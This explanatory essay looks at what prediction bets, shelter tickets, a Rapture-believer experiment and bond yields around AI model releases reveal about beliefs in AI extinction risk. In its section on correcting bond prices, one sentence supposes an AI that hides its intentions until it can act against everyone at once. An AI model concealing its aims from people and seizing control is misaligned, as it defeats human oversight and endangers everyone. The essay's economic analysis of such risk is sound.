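In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen urges worriers to spend 5,000 or 10,000 a year on put options. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, and the ones Cowen recommends pay off only after a very large fall in the market. The buyer pays at the outset and can lose no more than that, so he has no debt to secure. Cowen was responding to the journalist Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will probably boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone. Cowen expects many of the bad scenarios to include a period of catastrophe when the options would pay out "well before everyone dies". If death comes without such a period, the options are worthless.

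Lermen's solution is to bet on policies that make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on building data centres. Suppose a pessimist bets $100 that the moratorium will pass. If it doesn't, he loses the money, but he expects to die sooner in that case anyway. If it does, he wins a larger sum and probably has time to use it. He pays his stake in advance and can bet against anyone with a view on the policy, including people who have never thought about doom.

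The advantage can be calculated. Let q be the chance that the moratorium passes, and assume that money is useful only to survivors. If the pessimist's chance of survival is s₁ with a moratorium and s₀ without one, the most he should pay for a coupon worth $1 if it passes is

qs₁ / (qs₁ + (1 − q)s₀).

With q = 10%, s₁ = 90% and s₀ = 45%, this comes to 18 cents. Someone who disregards doom would pay at most 10 cents. The pessimist can therefore profit, by his own estimate, from a bet that looks poor to everyone else. But if many pessimists bought such coupons, the price would overstate the chance of a moratorium.

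The calculation assumes that money is equally useful to survivors with or without the policy. One critic argued that, for someone who wants to reduce the risk, the value of money peaks when decent policies pass or narrowly fail. If excellent policies pass, the danger is over and money can do little more to reduce it. If nothing comes close to passing, it is too late for money to help. The critic found it hard to say which side of that peak a given policy would fall on. A pessimist might then do better to bet against the moratorium. Lermen answered that he had mainly meant money for ordinary spending, which would keep its value if a policy shut AI down. Another commenter noted that $100 staked on a moratorium is also a $100 bounty for anyone who can block it.

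Hanson's shelter tickets avoid debt in a different way, because the buyer pays in advance for something he can use during the disaster. *Compare Refuge, Resort* puts the cost of a shelter with four years of supplies for 36 people at $2 million, or just under $14,000 per person per year. Hanson conceded in *Refuge Markets* that ticket sales would not cover the whole operation, so somebody would have to subsidise it for the information and the better chance of human survival. He thought the tickets would escape gambling laws because they are contracts for a physical service.

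With tickets, the pessimist bears the risk of default, since the people running the shelter might turn him away. Hanson argued that prices would still be informative as long as ticket holders had a substantial chance of admission. A commenter on his first proposal expected the authorities to confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Another commenter, at Overcoming Bias, thought the tickets were so unlikely to be usable that their prices would predict disasters poorly.

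*Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* argues more broadly that under such schemes, including Hanson's, a rational bettor makes money only if the disaster happens. Someone who correctly warned of a danger that the world narrowly escaped would be left with a useless ticket. But Hanson's tickets are transferable, so a holder who bought early could profit from a near miss by selling during the alarm, when others wanted a place in the shelter.

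## What such payments reveal about belief

Someone who prefers $5 today to $500 in a month may be certain that the world is about to end, but they may also be extremely impatient or doubt that the $500 will ever arrive. In May 2011, Augenblick, Cunha and two other economists found a way to separate these explanations, described in *The Economics of Faith* (2012). They offered the choice to followers of Harold Camping, an American radio preacher who had announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May.

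Camping taught that the saved would ascend to heaven that day, while everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until God destroyed it in October, so money would be useless to both groups. The researchers set up a table outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, on the two Sundays before the last weekend. For comparison, they recruited members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ's return and a day of judgment, but they reject attempts to date it. The final sample contained 23 followers of Camping's Family Radio network and 29 Adventists.

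### Five dollars before the Rapture

Each participant received a sheet showing 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The smallest amount circled was their cutoff. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball from a bag. If the participant had circled the amount on that ball, they got a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead. If not, they got a $5 cheque they could cash at once.

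This procedure, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, rewards honest answers because the cutoff doesn't affect which ball comes out. Someone who would accept $20 later but circles only amounts above $50 gains nothing, and gets $5 instead of $30 if the $30 ball comes out.

The Adventists had a median cutoff of $7. The Family Radio followers had a median of $500, the top of the scale, and only one of the 23 had a lower cutoff, of $200. To turn these figures into a probability, let d be the value today of a dollar promised in four weeks if the world is sure to survive, p the probability of the Rapture, and v the cutoff. A person who is indifferent between the two payments satisfies

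5 = d(1 − p)v.

Few of the Adventists believed in Camping's date, so p is about zero for them and d is 5/7, or 0.71. If the Family Radio followers valued later money the same way, then 1 − p is 5/(0.71 × 500), or 1.4%, and p is 98.6%. This is a minimum, because most of them might also have refused more than $500.

Without the Adventists, the $500 cutoff would show only that d(1 − p) was 1% or less, which could mean extreme faith or extreme impatience. The Adventists' choices provide an estimate of d. If both groups trusted the researchers equally, this estimate also accounts for default risk, because d includes any doubt that a stranger's cheque will clear. The result hardly depends on the exact value of d. If Camping's followers valued later money half as much as the Adventists did, the minimum for p would still be 97.2%.

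The design also avoids two problems with the bets on AI. Participants never had to repay anything, so nobody needed collateral. They chose in private, so none of them could have been seeking publicity, as Colbourn was.

Augenblick and colleagues also tested whether people believe less when belief costs them more money. They randomly assigned participants to groups whose choices had either a 50% chance of counting or a 6% chance (four heads in a row). A participant willing to accept any later payment above $5 would receive $79 on average if the choice counted. Refusing all such payments would therefore cost a doubter about $37 on average in the 50% group and less than $5 in the 6% group. The researchers found no significant difference in cutoffs between the groups.

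The test included only 23 believers, though, so it could have missed a modest effect. The participants were volunteers, and about half of those approached withdrew after reading the consent form. Some people refused because the survey resembled gambling or work on the Sabbath. They were probably the stricter believers, so the sample may understate the group's conviction.

The small stakes are a more serious limitation. Ethics rules kept the researchers from testing whether a believer would also have turned down $5,000 or $5 million. Someone who thinks salvation requires complete faith might see circling any amount as an act of doubt, and readily give up $37 to avoid it. So the 98.6% may partly measure loyalty to a doctrine rather than a forecast.

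Camping's followers had also agreed on a single day, less than a month away, whereas people who fear AI have no agreed date. When the day passed, members of an online forum proposed one new date after another, usually within a day of posting, until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. Ordinary impatience could not have produced the $500 cutoffs when the wait was so short, but it matters a great deal over the 13 years of Caplan's first bet.

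### Why doom should raise interest rates

Government bonds cover the longer periods that matter for AI, and the people who trade them have far more than $5 at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that bond prices can be used to forecast the arrival of AI as important as the industrial revolution. An investor who expects to be much richer in 2040 has less reason to save for 2040, and one who expects to be dead by then has no reason to. In both cases people save less and try to borrow more, so long-term real interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

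The simplest version of this theory is a standard result called the Ramsey rule:

r ≈ ρ + γg + m.

Here ρ is time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and m is the yearly risk of extinction. The factor γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, and economists often set it at about 2. If γ is 2, one more percentage point of growth adds two points to the interest rate, while one more point of extinction risk adds one.

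The predicted effects on interest rates are large. Chow and colleagues define the good outcome as AI that pushes world growth above 30% a year. If investors were sure of such growth in a given period, rates for that period would rise by dozens of percentage points. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add about seven percentage points to the ten-year rate.

Their evidence mostly concerns growth. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, they find that high real rates tended to precede high growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They find a similar link using survey forecasts of inflation for 89 countries. For extinction, they rely on theory and on research into how people's risk of death affects their saving, since there is no past episode in which bond investors expected everyone to die.

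The 2026 version of their paper keeps the claim that either prospect raises long-term real rates, as Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note in a study of AI and interest rates. The 2026 version also allows that AI could lower rates if it makes people less certain what they will be able to afford, so that they save more as a precaution.

Nicholas Decker raised another difficulty, which Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) discussed. Growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones, and people might save more to buy the new ones. Somebody who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040, for example, has a good reason to save for it. This weakens the link between growth and interest rates but doesn't affect the argument about extinction.

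### Who would correct the price?

Yudkowsky replied to the bond-market argument in 2023 by asking why prices would reflect a forecast of doom. Prices are usually accurate because a trader who spots a mistake can buy what is underpriced or sell what is overpriced, then profit when everyone else comes to agree about what happened. After extinction, nobody is left to agree or to pay the trader. A trader who foresees extinction therefore has no incentive to move the price, so calm markets are not evidence of safety.

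Suppose a trader is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2035 and thinks that ten-year real rates should be 10% rather than 3%. He borrows an inflation-linked bond and sells it, planning to buy it back for less once its yield rises. If other investors never become alarmed, the price doesn't fall. He pays the bond's owner interest every year until he dies in 2035, so he loses money even though his forecast was correct. Investors who ignored the danger earn their 3%. People who are right normally profit at the expense of people who are wrong, but here the reverse would happen until the world ended.

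One answer is that the trader doesn't need anybody to agree with him. He can borrow and spend the money now, or simply stop saving, and so benefit before the world ends. Chow and colleagues expect fear of extinction to affect interest rates in this way. The answer is sound in principle, but the interest rate would then reflect the average opinion of everyone with money to lend, and a correct minority would barely move it. In an ordinary market, a few well-informed traders can correct a large mistake because they can keep raising money to bet against it. Someone who only spends his own savings, and the little he can honestly borrow, can have only a small effect.

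Another answer is that the danger might become obvious before it becomes fatal. If AI causes a frantic investment boom or a series of disasters in 2033, other investors will revise their forecasts, yields will jump, and the trader can buy back his bond at a profit while there is still time to spend it. Cowen's advice to buy put options also depends on having time between the first clear signs of danger and the end. This answer works well for a slow loss of control that everybody can see, but badly for an AI that hides its intentions until it can act against everyone at once.

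Yudkowsky's argument is weaker when applied to forecasts of rapid growth, because a trader who is right will be alive to collect, though he may not care much about the money if everyone has become rich. Low real interest rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect an AI boom than that they don't expect extinction. They are still some evidence about extinction, because most investors who believed AI would soon be powerful enough to kill everyone would presumably see some chance that it would make them rich instead.

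### Bond yields when new models appear

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026) studied how yields change when news about AI arrives. Their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. The Ramsey rule predicts that long-term yields would rise if investors treated each release as a sign of faster growth or greater danger.

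Yields fell on both ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS, the inflation-linked kind. The average decline was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and it lasted for about six weeks after the model's release. Much of the movement came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the model.

To test whether this was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result as extreme as theirs would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days on either side, it would occur about 13% of the time, which is weak evidence.

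The pattern is clearer when the releases are split by how forecasts changed around them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. They did not rise significantly around the 13, possibly because those releases were not really bad news about AI progress. On a separate question, the estimated chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly on average around those releases too.

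Taken at face value in a simple model with γ at 2, the estimates imply that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly probability of an "extreme outcome" by 0.098 points, or did some of each. The extreme outcomes are extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters, and the model treats them identically, much as Yudkowsky's 2007 contract did. If all 30 releases affected only the probability of an extreme outcome, that yearly probability would have fallen by 2.9 points in total. Investors would have had to start in late 2022 by assigning a probability of at least 26% over ten years, then lower it as AI models improved. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates surprisingly large.

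They also report a test that counts against this explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio changed around the releases for bonds of nine years or more, although the evidence is marginal at some maturities. Something other than the probability of an extreme outcome must therefore have changed as well. The ratio in this test cancels the probability of extinction, whereas the ratio in Hanson's comparison of refuge and resort tickets cancels the interest rate and leaves the probability of disaster.

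*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), by the New York University economist Caleb Maresca, presents a different model, which can reconcile falling yields with optimism about AI. In his model, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who depend on wages expect to become poorer even as the economy booms, so they want safe savings and accept a low return on them. Other economists suggest that yields fall because AI enriches wealthy people who save most of what they gain, or because faster growth makes the US government more likely to pay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for the last idea, because the cost of insuring against a US default barely changed around the releases.

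People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same falls in yields. When an earlier version of the paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the title's question with "No". The paper's 2026 version concludes that investors may well take the possibility seriously, since yields on bonds unrelated to AI companies move when a new model comes out. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is only about whether investors are paying attention, not whether they expect to become rich, lose their jobs or die.

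### Real yields at the end of 2026

Yields have since risen substantially. The ten-year US real yield began 2026 at 1.94% and fell to 1.72% on 27 February, according to Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). At the end of March, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still explaining why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth. By early December the yield had reached 2.95%, as Lange (2026) reported in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026) gives its long-term average as 0.99%.

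This is the direction that Chow and colleagues predicted, but there are more ordinary explanations. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the rise to heavy bond sales by technology companies building data centres and by governments running large deficits. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, attributed it almost entirely to the US budget deficit. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mainly because investors expected faster growth. If the same share applied to the real yield's rise since February, AI would account for about a quarter of a percentage point.

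Even a strong belief in AI might raise the safe interest rate only slightly. In Wachter and Wachter's model (*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, 2026), AI brings expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of uncertainty, but raises that rate by only about half a percentage point.

Fear of extinction could explain the whole rise since February only if investors now put the ten-year risk about 11 percentage points higher than they did then. Even if the entire 2.95% compensated investors for that risk, with nothing for waiting or ordinary growth, the implied chance of extinction would be about 25% over ten years. Colbourn is borrowing at about seven times the US government's ten-year rate. Evidently, either investors as a group don't share his view or, as Yudkowsky argued, those who do can't profit by moving the price to reflect it.
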